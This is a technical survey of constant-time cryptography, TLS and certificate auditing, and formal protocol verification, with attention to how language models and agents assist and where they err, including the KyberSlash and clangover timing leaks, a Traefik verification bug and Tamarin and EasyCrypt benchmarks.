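Decryption in ML-KEM, formerly Kyber, produces 256 numbers from 0 to 3,328, each of which stands for one bit of a secret message. Numbers near the middle of the range mean 1, and numbers near either end mean 0. Kyber's reference code converted each number t with the formula

bit = ⌊(2t + 1664) / 3329⌋ mod 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For t = 1,700 the quotient is 5,064/3,329, which rounds down to 1.

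The source code had no branches or memory addresses that depended on secrets, and compilers usually turn division by a fixed number into a faster multiplication. But the compiler GCC generally emits a division instruction when the option -Os is used to make the code compact, and that instruction takes longer for some numbers than for others.

Bernstein and colleagues named this flaw KyberSlash, after the slash that means division in C, and demonstrated two attacks. The first used the timing of the division in the formula above to recover a key on a Raspberry Pi 2 after about 1.8 million decryptions, which took two to four hours. The second used the division that compresses the ciphertext. Its timing is harmless when the sender encrypts, because the ciphertext is public. But the receiver re-encrypts each decrypted message as a check, and the timing of that step reveals information about how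 a forged ciphertext decrypted. This attack took less than four minutes on a small microcontroller. Both attacks succeeded in all ten trials.

A programmer can fix the flaw by replacing the division with an explicit multiplication. Since 2²⁸/3329 is about 80,635.5, multiplying by 80,635 and dropping the last 28 bits gives nearly the same quotient. This fails for only one of the 3,329 inputs, t = 2,497. The numerator there is 6,658, exactly twice 3,329, so the quotient should be 2, but the multiplication gives 1.99999, which rounds down to 1 and flips the bit. A test with 1,000 random inputs would miss the error about 74% of the time. Adding 1,665 instead of 1,664 to the numerator corrects it. Trail of Bits advises checking such replacements over the full range of inputs.

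The same kind of mistake turned up in January 2026 in RustCrypto's code for ML-DSA. RustSec, which publishes security advisories for Rust, explains that the code divided a number derived from the secret key. The maintainers replaced the division with Barrett reduction, which uses multiplication. According to GCVE's *GHSA hcp2 x6j4 29j7* (2026), an analyser that looks for division instructions in compiled code found the mistake.

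### Clangover and the branch that came back

ML-KEM encryption converts each message bit to 0 or 1,665. To avoid a branch, the reference code negated the bit to make a mask. A 0 stays as sixteen zeros, while a 1 becomes −1, stored as sixteen ones. A bitwise AND of the mask with 1,665 then gives 0 or 1,665, using the same instructions in both cases.

Versions 15 to 18 of the Clang compiler undid this protection under several common settings. According to the security company PQShield, Clang inferred that the mask could only be all zeros or all ones and replaced it with a branch it estimated to be faster. In the inner loop, the safe source code compiled to the same instructions as a naive version with an "if".

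This flaw, known as clangover, affects a small part of a decryption that takes more than 100,000 processor cycles. Even so, *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* (Purnal, 2024) reports an attack that recovered an ML-KEM-512 key on a laptop in about ten minutes by timing whole decryptions.

The Kyber team moved the selection into a separate file, where Clang could not infer that the condition had only two possible values. Bernstein replied to Purnal that a compiler that optimises across files could defeat this fix. He preferred to XOR the bit with a variable that always holds 0 but is declared "volatile", so the compiler must assume its value may change at any time. In the same discussion, Michael Scott showed a masked selection that compiled to one safe instruction on Intel processors but to a branch on RISC-V.

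In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) ran 44,604 tests on eight cryptographic libraries compiled for six types of processor. They found leaks that compilers had introduced on every type of processor and at every optimisation level, including in HACL*, whose source code had been formally proved free of such leaks.

Geimer and Maurice traced the leaks in their examples to a few optimisations and turned these off with compiler options. This removed every leak that the compilers had added to constant-time source code. The average slowdown was 3.3% for the library BearSSL with Clang and about 1% or less for Mbed TLS. The options have to be used together, because one of them, -fno-vectorize, can expose clangover when used alone. Purnal found that Clang's ordinary -O2 setting also produces a safe vectorised version, which the program seems to choose when it runs, and -fno-vectorize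 removes that version.

A more direct remedy is a command that compilers must not optimise into a branch. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes one for LLVM, which Clang and the Rust compiler use. The command was still under review in December 2025.

### What each kind of check can prove

A statistical timing test runs the program many times with two sets of inputs and checks whether the average times differ. The tool dudect, for example, may compare one fixed input with random ones. If individual timings have a standard deviation of 100 cycles, and n is the number of measurements in each set, the test statistic is

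t = difference / (100 · √(2/n)).

A common threshold for reporting a leak is a t-statistic of 4.5. Detecting a 20-cycle difference at this threshold takes about 1,000 measurements per set, and detecting a one-cycle difference takes about 405,000. A test that finds no leak may therefore have taken too few measurements.

Other tools inspect what the program does instead of measuring its speed. TIMECOP marks secret data as uninitialised memory and runs the program under Valgrind, the memory checker from the Debian case, so warnings about decisions based on uninitialised data point to decisions based on secrets. Valgrind does not normally check division, so Bernstein and colleagues added that check and tested more than 1,000 implementations. Microwalk, which Geimer and Maurice used, runs a program with different secrets and compares the branches it takes and the memory addresses it accesses.

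These tools can miss leaks on paths that the tests never reach. Formal tools are meant to cover every input, but *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations* (2024) explains that the proofs are difficult because they must compare pairs of runs with the same public data and different secrets. Human reasoning about such code is also unreliable. The TLS library s2n-tls had two protections against a known timing attack, but a variant of the attack could still recover session cookies.

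| Method | What a clean result establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Timing test (dudect) | No detectable difference for these inputs on this machine | Small leaks, rare inputs and other processors |
| Running the program with marked or varied secrets (TIMECOP, Microwalk) | No leak of the types checked on the paths that ran | Untested paths |
| Proof about the compiler's intermediate code (ct-verif) | No secret branches or addresses for any input, if the secrets are marked correctly | Branches that later stages of compilation add |
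| Symbolic analysis of the compiled program (Binsec/Rel) | No secret branches or addresses on any path up to the limit explored | Longer paths, and variable-time instructions unless the tool checks for them |
| Language model reading source or assembly | Nothing certain | Any of these leaks |

A model can still do work that the tools can't, such as recognising which values are secret.

### What models have found and repaired

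The clearest published discovery is a timing leak that AISLE's AI system found in August 2025 in OpenSSL's code for SM2, a Chinese signature standard, on 64-bit ARM processors. Fort (2025), in *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025*, traces the leak to a function that computes modular inverses. The function keeps halving its working numbers while they are even, so the number of steps depends on the input. In a signature, that input depends on the secret nonce, and partial knowledge of enough nonces can reveal the private key.

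The faulty code had been in OpenSSL for about two years. OpenSSL followed AISLE's approach by switching to constant-time inversion. NVD's *CVE-2025-9231 Detail* confirms that the measurements showed a timing signal, but adds that the reporter did not try to recover a key over a network. Whether a remote attack is possible matters because, as Brumley explains, OpenSSL's policy since 2019 excludes leaks that an attacker can exploit only from the same machine. Fort gives no figures for false positives or missed leaks, and does not say whether anyone checked the compiled fix.

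Trail of Bits has published instructions and an analyser that let Claude review code for timing leaks. The analyser compiles the code and flags dangerous instructions, but it can't tell whether they handle secrets. It would flag both of these divisions:

```c
int num_blocks = data_len / 16;
int32_t q = secret_coef / GAMMA2;
```

The first warning is a false positive because the message length is public. The second flags a division of part of a private key, which is secret. The model has to trace each value to its source and explain its verdict. Trail of Bits warns that the main misuse of the analyser is reporting its raw output as vulnerabilities.

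An agent can also trust a clean result too much. By default, the analyser reports only division, remainders and weak random numbers. It leaves out branches that depend on secrets and early-exit comparisons unless the agent adds `--warnings`, and even then it can print "PASSED" above a list of warnings. Trail of Bits supplies small test files with known answers but no error rate for the model's verdicts.

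Automated repairs need the same scrutiny. Many try to make both sides of a branch take the same time. *DISARM* (Suha, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) bases its repairs on timings from real embedded devices, because most earlier methods ignored the hardware. Having equal running times is a weaker property than being constant-time, since the two sides may still use different memory addresses.

There seems to be no published measurement of how often models write leaky code when asked for constant-time code. Security advice had only a weak effect in the CIPHER study by Manolov and colleagues, which gives some reason for concern, but that study did not test timing specifically. A fair test would have to examine the compiled programs, because a model could write source code as careful as the Kyber team's and the compiler could still introduce a timing leak, as it did in clangover.

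### A workable order for a review

1. The model marks the secrets. These include keys, nonces, decrypted messages and anything computed from them, and the search should extend beyond the cryptographic algorithms. Brumley found a leak in how OpenSSL and BoringSSL load elliptic-curve private keys, because both accept keys of varying length.
2. The model lists suspicious branches, lookups, divisions and comparisons, and writes test programs that reach them. Better coverage at this stage makes the results of TIMECOP or Microwalk more informative.
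3. The team compiles the code with the settings and processors it will ship, and runs the checking tools. One configuration is not enough. In a Trail of Bits test, GCC emitted a division by a constant at every optimisation level for RISC-V, but only at the two compact-code levels for Intel and 64-bit ARM.
4. The model examines each alarm. If it concludes that a value is public, it records this as an explicit mark in the test, and the tool runs again. A person can then review each exception. Some are legitimate, such as the decision to discard a failed signature attempt in ML-DSA and start again.
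5. After a repair, the team checks that the new code gives the same answers, recompiles it and repeats the third step. The repair counts as confirmed only if the tool finds no leak in the compiled program, and the team has to run the tool again after every compiler upgrade.

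## Checking TLS, certificates and cryptographic settings

A server can run constant-time code from a well-audited library and still accept weak connections, because its administrator chooses which of the library's options to allow. A scanning program can test most of these options by connecting to the server, but it can't check whether a setting does what the person who wrote it intended.

### What a TLS connection negotiates

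At the start of a connection, the client sends a list of the TLS versions and algorithms it supports, and the server picks a combination it also supports. The two sides must agree on the TLS version, how to exchange a key, how the server proves its identity, which cipher encrypts the data and which hash function to use.

In TLS 1.2, the cipher suite name specifies the key exchange, signature algorithm, encryption and hash. In TLS_ECDHE_RSA_WITH_AES_128_GCM_SHA256, ECDHE is an elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman exchange, RSA is the server's signature algorithm, AES-128-GCM encrypts the data and SHA-256 is the hash. TLS 1.3 shortens the name to TLS_AES_128_GCM_SHA256 because the client and server negotiate the key exchange and signature separately.

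The last E in ECDHE stands for ephemeral. Both sides create new secrets for each session and then discard them. This gives forward secrecy, which means that someone who records the traffic today and steals the server's private key next year still can't decrypt it. With the older RSA key exchange, the stolen key would decrypt every recorded session.

### What the client must check in a certificate

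1. Chain. An issuer signs the server's certificate, another may sign the issuer's, and so on up to a root that the client already trusts. The client verifies every signature.
2. Name. The address the user asked for must appear in the certificate. Otherwise, anyone with a valid certificate for their own site could pose as a bank.
3. Dates. The current time must fall between the certificate's start and end dates.
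4. Permitted use. A certificate states what its key may do. If clients ignored this, the owner of any website could sign certificates for other websites.
5. Revocation. The authority may have withdrawn the certificate early, for example after a theft of the key. The client can download a list of withdrawn certificates, query the authority through a protocol called OCSP, or accept a recent signed OCSP answer that the website sends along, which is called stapling.

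Revocation is the least dependable of the five. Many clients accept a certificate if their OCSP query gets no answer, and an attacker who can intercept the connection can often block the query. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) attributes OCSP's long decline to this soft failure, leaks of private information and unreliable infrastructure.

The client must also verify the server's signature on the handshake, which proves that the server holds the private key. Bertie, the Cryspen TLS client that accepted any certificate, made only this check. Symbolic Software found that it took the public key from the certificate without checking the issuer, dates or name. An attacker could therefore create a key, put it in a self-signed certificate and impersonate any site.

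### The auditor's checklist

The ratings of TLS versions and signature algorithms below come from *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Security guidelines version 2025-05* (2025), published by NCSC, the Dutch government's cyber security agency. The certificate lifetimes come from the certificate authority DigiCert.

| Item | Accept | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol version | TLS 1.3, plus TLS 1.2 for older clients | Every version of SSL, TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 |
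| Cipher | Authenticated encryption, such as AES-GCM | 3DES, RC4, no encryption, and CBC where clients allow |
| Key exchange | Ephemeral Diffie–Hellman, alone or combined with ML-KEM | RSA key exchange |
| Server authentication | A certificate with an RSA, ECDSA or EdDSA key | Anonymous connections |
| Certificate lifetime | Up to 200 days if issued from 15 March 2026, or 398 if issued earlier | Anything longer on a public website |
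| SSH host key | The client compares it with a trusted copy | The client accepts any key |

The last row matters because SSH usually works without certificate authorities. Instead, the client stores the server's host key and compares it at the next connection. In Go, a programmer can turn this check off with `ssh.InsecureIgnoreHostKey`. The code of the login system Casdoor used this function (CVE-2024-41264), and Andersson and Monperrus explain that attackers could then impersonate trusted servers.

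### A faulty configuration, line by line

Suppose a shop's web server, nginx, has these settings:

```nginx
server {
    listen 443 ssl default_server;
    server_name shop.example;
    ssl_certificate     /etc/tls/shop.pem;
    ssl_certificate_key /etc/tls/shop.key;
    ssl_protocols       TLSv1 TLSv1.2 TLSv1.3;
    ssl_ciphers         ECDHE-RSA-AES128-GCM-SHA256:AES128-SHA;

    location /pay/ {
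        proxy_pass https://pay.internal;
    }
}
```

The file shop.pem holds only the shop's own certificate, which an intermediate authority issued on 1 March 2026 and which is valid for 397 days. The script that installs updates connects with `ssh -o StrictHostKeyChecking=no`.

- Version: remove TLSv1. Most clients will choose TLS 1.3 anyway, but an attacker may be able to push a connection down to an older version that the server still offers. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of TLS servers, therefore counts a server as offering obsolete protocols even if it prefers TLS 1.3.
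- Cipher and key exchange: remove AES128-SHA. This is OpenSSL's short name for RSA key exchange with AES in CBC mode. It lacks forward secrecy, and both parts have a history of oracle attacks.
- Chain: add the intermediate authority's certificate to shop.pem. Clients that don't already have it can't connect the shop's certificate to a trusted root.
- Lifetime: leave the certificate alone. The 200-day limit doesn't apply to a certificate issued two weeks before it took effect. But this one expires on 2 April 2027, when its replacement may last only 100 days, so the shop should automate renewal.
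- Payment server: add `proxy_ssl_verify on;` and the path of a trusted root certificate. By default, nginx encrypts the connection to pay.internal without checking who is at the other end.
- SSH: store the server's host key with the script and turn strict checking back on.

Nginx configuration files list cryptographic settings in plain text, so researchers can study them in bulk. *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS Automated Configuration Profiling and Hybrid PQC Deployment* (2026) draws on 8,443 nginx files from public GitHub projects. These files contain 5,982 server blocks with TLS turned on. About a third of the files came from archived projects, so their settings may differ from those on running servers.

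### The Traefik setting that did the opposite

A configuration can look correct and still fail, as happened with Traefik, a program that forwards web requests to other servers. In June 2025, it gained an experimental feature that let people moving from nginx keep their existing settings. One of these, proxy-ssl-verify, controls whether Traefik checks the certificates of the servers it forwards requests to.

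Go's TLS library has a setting for the same choice, but its name, InsecureSkipVerify, has the opposite sense. Traefik's code, slightly simplified, translated one into the other like this:

```go
InsecureSkipVerify: proxySSLVerify == "on"
```

Turning verification on therefore made Go skip it. AISLE's *CVE-2025-66491* explains that the company's AI analyser found the flaw and that the fix replaced "on" with "off" in this line. A unit test covered the setting, but it passed because the inverted result had been written in as the expected one. The flaw lasted about five months, from version 3.5.0 to 3.6.2. NVD's *CVE-2025-66491 Detail* confirms that it allowed attackers to intercept traffic that operators believed was protected.

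The code treats a missing setting as "off", so the fix also changed what happens when an operator writes nothing:

| proxy-ssl-verify | Traefik 3.5.0 to 3.6.2 | Traefik 3.6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| on | Skips the check | Checks the certificate |
| off | Checks the certificate | Skips the check |
| Missing | Checks the certificate | Skips the check |

AISLE suggested "off" as a stopgap for operators who couldn't upgrade immediately. Anyone who used it has to change the setting back when upgrading, or the new version will skip the check.

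A syntax checker would accept the value "on", and a scan of Traefik's public address would show nothing wrong, because the unchecked connection is between Traefik and the server behind it. The reliable test is to put a server with an invalid certificate behind Traefik, turn verification on and see whether the connection fails. A connection to a second server with a valid certificate should still succeed. An agent can run both tests in minutes.

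### What scanners and linters already do

Testssl.sh tries TLS versions and ciphers against a server and lists the ones it accepts. SSL Labs runs similar checks on public websites. TLSAssistant, from the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, compares a server with national guidelines. Having a model read the server's configuration is a poor substitute for these checks. For example, OpenSSL 3 does not allow TLS 1.0 at its default security level, so a server may reject that version even if its configuration allows it.

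The login server Dex accepted old TLS versions (CVE-2024-23656) even though its code set TLS 1.2 as the minimum, because a new feature for reloading certificates did not apply that setting. A scan of the running server would have revealed this at once.

Certificate linters check certificates against fixed rules. Zlint had 594 rules when Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates*. *From Public-Key Linting to Operational Post-Quantum X.509 Assurance for ML-KEM and ML-DSA* (2026) describes a rule-based linter for post-quantum keys and certificates that caught all 27 invalid cases in a test set and flagged none of the 21 valid ones. The test set is small, but that result leaves little room for a language model to improve on it. A linter can't detect whether clients check the certificate.

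A model is more useful once the scanner has finished. It can explain that AES128-SHA is a problem because of its key exchange and CBC mode, not because of the known collisions in SHA-1, which don't break the message authentication code used here. A model running as an agent can also follow the included configuration files to the line that needs changing, edit it and scan again. Finding the right file matters because in many versions of nginx, the protocol list of an address's default server applies to every site on that address, so editing another site's list has no effect.

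Compatibility takes more judgement. Suppose 0.3% of the shop's connections use TLS 1.0, all from old payment terminals. A model can find this in the logs and suggest a separate address for the terminals, so that other customers are unaffected. The NCSC treats such exceptions as business decisions. It wants whoever is responsible for the application to approve them, and it wants measurable criteria for ending them, such as a date or a share of users.

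### Deriving rules and tests from standards

Models can also compare software with its standard, but they make many mistakes when they turn a standard into tests. Zhang and colleagues used a GPT-4-based tool to extract rules for certificates with international text, such as Chinese company names. It produced 95 rules, 50 of which Zlint lacked. The team reviewed them by hand and confirmed they were correct, but did not report an error rate for the model's first drafts. A linter then applied the rules to 34.8 million certificates and found that 249,281 (0.72%) broke at least one. The new rules accounted for a third of these.

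This design uses the model once, to write rules that people check, and an ordinary program then applies those rules to the certificates. Kozyreva and Hoque (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, show what can happen without the human check. Their program altered the rules for the format of RSA signatures, which many certificates carry, in 1,500 ways. GPT-5-nano, a small model, then wrote a script for each version to generate test inputs. Of the scripts, 99.8% ran, but only 17.5% followed the altered rules faithfully.

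| What the script did | Share |
|---|---|
| Followed the altered rules | 17.5% |
| Made the change but got the padding length wrong | 26.8% |
| Dropped some rules because the altered set contradicted itself | 29.3% |
| Dropped some rules for no clear reason | 18.0% |
| Ignored the change | 1.1% |
| Produced meaningless strings | 7.1% |
| Failed to run | 0.2% |

The contradictions weren't the model's fault, but leaving those cases out raises the faithful share only to about 25%.

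The padding errors are simple arithmetic mistakes. With a 2,048-bit key, the signed block has 256 bytes. Three are fixed and, with SHA-256, 51 hold the hash and its label, which leaves 202 for padding. To test whether a library wrongly ignores a stray byte at the end, the script has to add that byte and cut the padding to 201 bytes. If it keeps all 202, the block is a byte too long, and the library may reject it for its length, in which case the test misses the flaw.

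The scripts still reproduced 10 of 13 known types of violation across 48 library implementations, including all five that could let someone forge a signature. They also exposed a new one in LibTomCrypt, which accepted a block without its first byte. Kozyreva and Hoque trace all three misses to unfaithful scripts. A larger model would probably do better, but running and printing varied output doesn't show that a script tests the right thing. *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation* (2025) raises the related problem that a test may fail because the model misread the standard, not because the code is wrong.

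Testers can avoid relying on the model's reading by giving the same certificate to several libraries and looking for disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that if a certificate lists two common names for its owner, PyOpenSSL picks the first and Go's library picks the last. Paracha, Posluns and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinating Certificates*, used language models to generate certificates for such comparisons, since even nonsensical ones can be good tests. Five libraries that each accept or reject a certificate can disagree in 2⁵ − 2 = 30 ways. The generated certificates produced 26 of these, compared with 20 for the best earlier tool.

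When libraries disagree, at least one of them is unusual, but a person still has to decide which is wrong, so totals from such studies can mislead. In *RAT*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how libraries read revocation lists, and their 23 results include features and enhancements as well as bugs. *RFCAudit* (2025) describes an agent that compares code directly with internet standards and reports 47 bugs in six protocols. Developers had acknowledged or fixed 20 of them, which is better evidence than the total.

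None of these studies tested a model on auditing or writing the settings of a live server, so their error rates don't directly apply to those tasks.

### Advice that used to be correct

A model can also fail by repeating a rule that used to be correct. *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) announced the April 2025 ballot that cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days, in stages, to 47 days from March 2029. A model whose training data ended before the ballot may have seen only the old limit, and newer models have still been trained on many years of pages that repeat it. If asked about the shop's renewal in April 2027, such a model might approve another 397-day certificate, which no public certificate authority would issue.

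Knowing the new rule but not its start date causes the opposite mistake, a false alarm about the shop's existing certificate. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by including the date each rule took effect. Without those dates, they would have counted 1.8 million faulty certificates instead of 249,281.

Administrators' guides long recommended OCSP stapling, but the setting now does nothing for certificates from Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, which shut down its OCSP service in August 2025.

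Older models made similar mistakes with algorithms and protocol versions. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024) reports that ChatGPT correctly rejected DES but recommended 3DES, which was already deprecated. In *APILOT* (2024), GitHub's Copilot suggested an obsolete Python constant that allows only TLS 1.2, not the newer TLS 1.3. *APILOT* overstates the problem by calling TLS 1.2 itself insecure, since NCSC still rates it sufficient.

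Official documents go out of date too. *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026) compares TLS guidelines from four agencies and finds large differences and late updates. The Dutch NCSC requires 128-bit strength, meaning an attacker would need about 2¹²⁸ guesses, while NIST still accepted 112 bits when NCSC published its guidelines. The same setting can therefore be acceptable in the United States but due for phase-out in the Netherlands. Even the CA/Browser Forum (2026), which sets the rules for public certificates, needed a ballot in July 2026 to replace an outdated "398 days" in its own guidelines, which limited how long a certificate authority could reuse its check of who controls a domain.

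An agent should therefore work from the current documents rather than from memory, and for each finding cite the rule's source and the date it took effect. Supplying one standard may not be enough, because later standards amend it. RFC 5280, the main certificate standard, allows email addresses with international domain names in the usual field, but RFC 9598 restricts that field to ASCII characters. Zhang and colleagues replaced such superseded passages before giving the text to the model.

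## Helping to prove protocols secure

Two programs can use sound primitives and follow a standard exactly but still be insecure, because of a flaw in how the standard combines its messages. Proof tools can find such flaws or rule them out, but they work on a formal model of the protocol, which experts have traditionally written by hand. Language models can now draft many of these formal models and write some of the proofs.

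### Lowe's attack on Needham–Schroeder

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a public-key protocol that lets two people confirm each other's identity:

1. Alice sends Bob a fresh nonce N₁ and her name, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob sends back N₁ and his own nonce N₂, encrypted with Alice's public key.
3. Alice returns N₂, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Only Bob can read the first message and only Alice can read the second, so each seems to have proved who they are. Gavin Lowe found a flaw 17 years later, which a dishonest user, Eve, can exploit if she has her own key pair and Alice chooses to contact her.

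| Step | From and to | Contents | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Eve | N₁, "Alice" | Eve |
| 2 | Eve, posing as Alice, to Bob | N₁, "Alice" | Bob |
| 3 | Bob to Alice, passed on by Eve | N₁, N₂ | Alice |
| 4 | Alice to Eve | N₂ | Eve |
| 5 | Eve, posing as Alice, to Bob | N₂ | Bob |

Eve can't read Bob's reply in step 3, but Alice thinks it came from Eve and decrypts N₂ for her. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, Eve can send it payment orders in Alice's name. The attack works no matter how strong the encryption is.

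Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to the second message. Alice, who expects a reply from Eve, sees "Bob" and stops.

### The symbolic model

The symbolic model treats cryptography as perfect so that tools can search for attacks on a protocol automatically. It represents messages as expressions rather than bits, and an attacker can decrypt a message only with the right key. The attacker controls the network, so they can read, block and alter messages, and send any message they can build from the parts they have.

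ProVerif and Tamarin are the main tools for this model. In ProVerif, users describe each participant as a process, and the tool works largely automatically. Tamarin users describe a protocol as rules and can guide the search by hand. Tamarin helped uncover a flaw in an early draft of TLS 1.3, according to *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026).

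In Tamarin, Bob's reply looks like this:

```text
rule Bob_replies:
  [ In(aenc(<na, $A>, pk(ltkB))), !Ltk($B, ltkB),
    !Pk($A, pkA), Fr(~nb) ]
--[ BobReplies($B, $A, na, ~nb) ]->
  [ Out(aenc(<na, ~nb>, pkA)), BobWaits($B, $A, na, ~nb) ]
```

The first pair of brackets lists what the rule needs: a message encrypted with Bob's public key, his private key, Alice's public key and a fresh nonce. The middle line records an event that security properties can refer to. The last line sends the reply and stores what Bob has to remember. Lowe's repair changes `<na, ~nb>` to `<na, ~nb, $B>`.

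One security property is that whenever Bob finishes a run with Alice, and the attacker has neither of their private keys, Alice took part in a run with Bob using the same two nonces. Tamarin looks for a sequence of rules that violates this property. For the original protocol, it can find Lowe's attack, in which Alice's run was with Eve. If every possibility ends in a contradiction, Tamarin has proved the property for any number of runs. The search may never end, because no algorithm can settle every such question.

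### The computational model

Symbolic tools can't express how likely an attack is to succeed. In the computational model, messages are strings of bits, the attacker is any program with limited running time, and a theorem bounds its chance of success. The proof usually changes the system in small steps from one version, called a game, to the next, and adds up how much each step can help the attacker.

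For AES in counter mode, suppose the attacker has to tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains:

1. Replace AES with a random permutation of the possible blocks. The attacker's chance of success changes by at most ε, the assumed limit on telling the two apart.
2. Replace the permutation with a random function, which can give the same output twice. After q blocks, this changes the chance by at most q²/2¹²⁹.
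3. If no counter value repeats, the keystream is now completely random, and the attacker can only guess.

The attacker therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + ε + q²/2¹²⁹. With 2³² blocks, the last term is 2⁻⁶⁵.

CryptoVerif searches for such sequences automatically, using a fixed set of game changes. EasyCrypt can express a much wider range of arguments, but its users have had to write every step themselves.

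### Where a language model can help

| Step | What the language model does | Example from Needham–Schroeder |
|---|---|---|
| Write the formal model | Translates a standard or program into rules | The rule for Bob's reply |
| State the properties | Turns security goals into exact queries | The query about Bob finishing a run |
| Supply helper lemmas | Suggests intermediate facts that shorten the search | The attacker never learns a nonce that Alice sends to an honest Bob |
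| Read an attack trace | Explains the attack and checks whether it is real | Eve uses Alice to decrypt N₂ |
| Propose a repair | Changes the protocol and runs the tool again | Add Bob's name to the second message |

Helper lemmas are the safest of these to delegate, because the prover must prove each one before relying on it, so a bad suggestion only wastes time. In a survey by Islam and colleagues, eight of the 12 Tamarin users said they often or almost always needed such lemmas.

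Stating the properties is riskier. *SecGoal* (2026) points out that protocol documents can run to hundreds of pages and leave their security goals implicit. An attack trace also needs careful reading, because it may result from a mistake in the formal model. Ten of the 12 Tamarin users checked suspicious traces by hand, and eight had corrected their formal models as a result.

A repair can go wrong if the agent changes the formal model to make the proof succeed. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects syntax automatically but sends any change to the protocol's meaning, such as an extra check or a weaker attacker, back to a person.

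### What the prover cannot check

A prover checks that a property follows from the formal model. It can catch a faulty argument like the one in KINDI's security proof, but it can't check whether the model matches the real protocol. If the model of Needham–Schroeder gives keys only to Alice and Bob, Eve can't take part as a user. This rules out Lowe's attack in the model, so the prover can approve the flawed protocol.

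A property can also be true for a trivial reason. Suppose a mistake in Alice's second rule makes her expect Bob's reply to be encrypted with his key instead of hers. She never accepts the genuine reply, so Bob never finishes a run with her. The prover then accepts any property that begins "Whenever Bob finishes a run with Alice", because that never happens.

*CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 left out the receiving steps and the security claims when translating an authentication protocol. Omissions like these can make a tool report an insecure protocol as safe.

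Experienced users have the same difficulty. In a survey by Islam and colleagues, half of the 16 respondents said they lacked a systematic way to check a formal model against the real protocol.

### From CryptoFormalEval to the tests of 2026

In *CryptoFormalEval* (2024), Curaba, D'Ambrosi and colleagues ran an early test of the whole process. They created 15 new protocols with known flaws, so that models could not have memorised them, and tried five models on five of the protocols. For each protocol, the model received a short description of the messages and a property the protocol violated, and had to write the Tamarin file, find the attack and explain it.

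None of the 25 attempts succeeded. Seven produced valid Tamarin code with conceptual mistakes, and the rest did worse. When asked to work out the attacks without Tamarin, OpenAI's o1-preview got four of the five right, so its main weakness was writing formal models. In one of Claude 3 Opus's attempts, Bob accepted only correctly formed ciphertexts, even though he didn't have the key to check them. That mistake stops the attacker from sending Bob anything else, which can hide an attack.

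By 2026, language models could write Tamarin code much more reliably. Li, Cai and colleagues tested them on 18 protocols, including Needham–Schroeder and SSH. A language model filled in a structured summary of each protocol, a person corrected it, and the language model then wrote the formal model. Tamarin accepted all 18 formal models written by GPT-5.5 and gave the expected results for 14. It accepted only one written by the older GPT-4o.

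The 14 successes include two formal models with serious errors. In the formal model of EDHOC, a key exchange for small devices, a single process plays both sides and checks a signature it has just made. The formal model of SSH treats values that the server created as if they had come from the other side. Both formal models leave out part of the exchange that an attacker could interfere with.

In *MASTA*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with ten protocols and 139 variants, 38 of which contained planted flaws. In their system, one agent writes the rules, another writes the properties, and a third reads Tamarin's results and decides which agent acts next. They compared the system with three general coding agents.

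| System and language model | Planted flaws found | Properties that matched the reference | Agreement with reference verdicts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASTA, Qwen 3.5-plus | 100% | 70% | 0.57 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96% | 59% | 0.53 |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.5-plus | 87% | 43% | 0.53 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 75% | 64% | 0.59 |

The perfect score for planted flaws is weak evidence of accuracy. A flaw counts as found if Tamarin refutes at least one property that should fail, so a formal model that wrongly refuted every property would also score 100%. The last column, which covers the unaltered protocols, shows that the verdicts were often wrong.

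Xiao and colleagues also report that several scores fell to zero when they removed the coordinating agent. That doesn't show that such an agent is essential, because OpenCode found most of the flaws using the same language model without one.

These benchmarks use planted or known flaws, so they don't measure how often agents discover new attacks. Li, Cai and colleagues also modelled session hijacking in the Model Context Protocol, but the two attacks Tamarin reproduced were already described in their source. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (2026) is closer to a search for new flaws, since its agents model 29 protocols from 28 makers of mobile and internet-connected products. *What You Code Is What We Prove* (2025) starts from code, translating the logic of Bluetooth apps into formal models.

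### Agents that write EasyCrypt proofs

Agents have made more progress on proving theorems that experts have already stated. In *ShannonProver*, Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models the definition of ChaCha20-Poly1305, an authenticated cipher used in TLS, and the theorem to prove. One agent divided the proof into games and lemmas, and others proved the lemmas in EasyCrypt. They finished in about five hours for about $420. Ma and colleagues estimate that the original proof took experts several person-months.

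Much of the gain came from the newer model. Claude Opus 5 also finished the proof in eight hours without ShannonProver, while Opus 4.8 failed.

The agents can waste time on steps that EasyCrypt accepts. In one run without ShannonProver's aids, an agent knew which lemma it needed about a procedure call, but it replaced the call with the procedure's code, so the lemma no longer applied. It spent 35 minutes on an unsuccessful attempt.

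EasyCrypt's public examples include the expert proof for ChaCha20-Poly1305, so the models may have seen it in training. The test on CMAC, a message authentication code, is more informative because its proof scripts are not public. Agents produced proofs for 299 of its 333 statements, 60 of them by reusing a proof of a matching statement. They did not finish proving the main security theorem.

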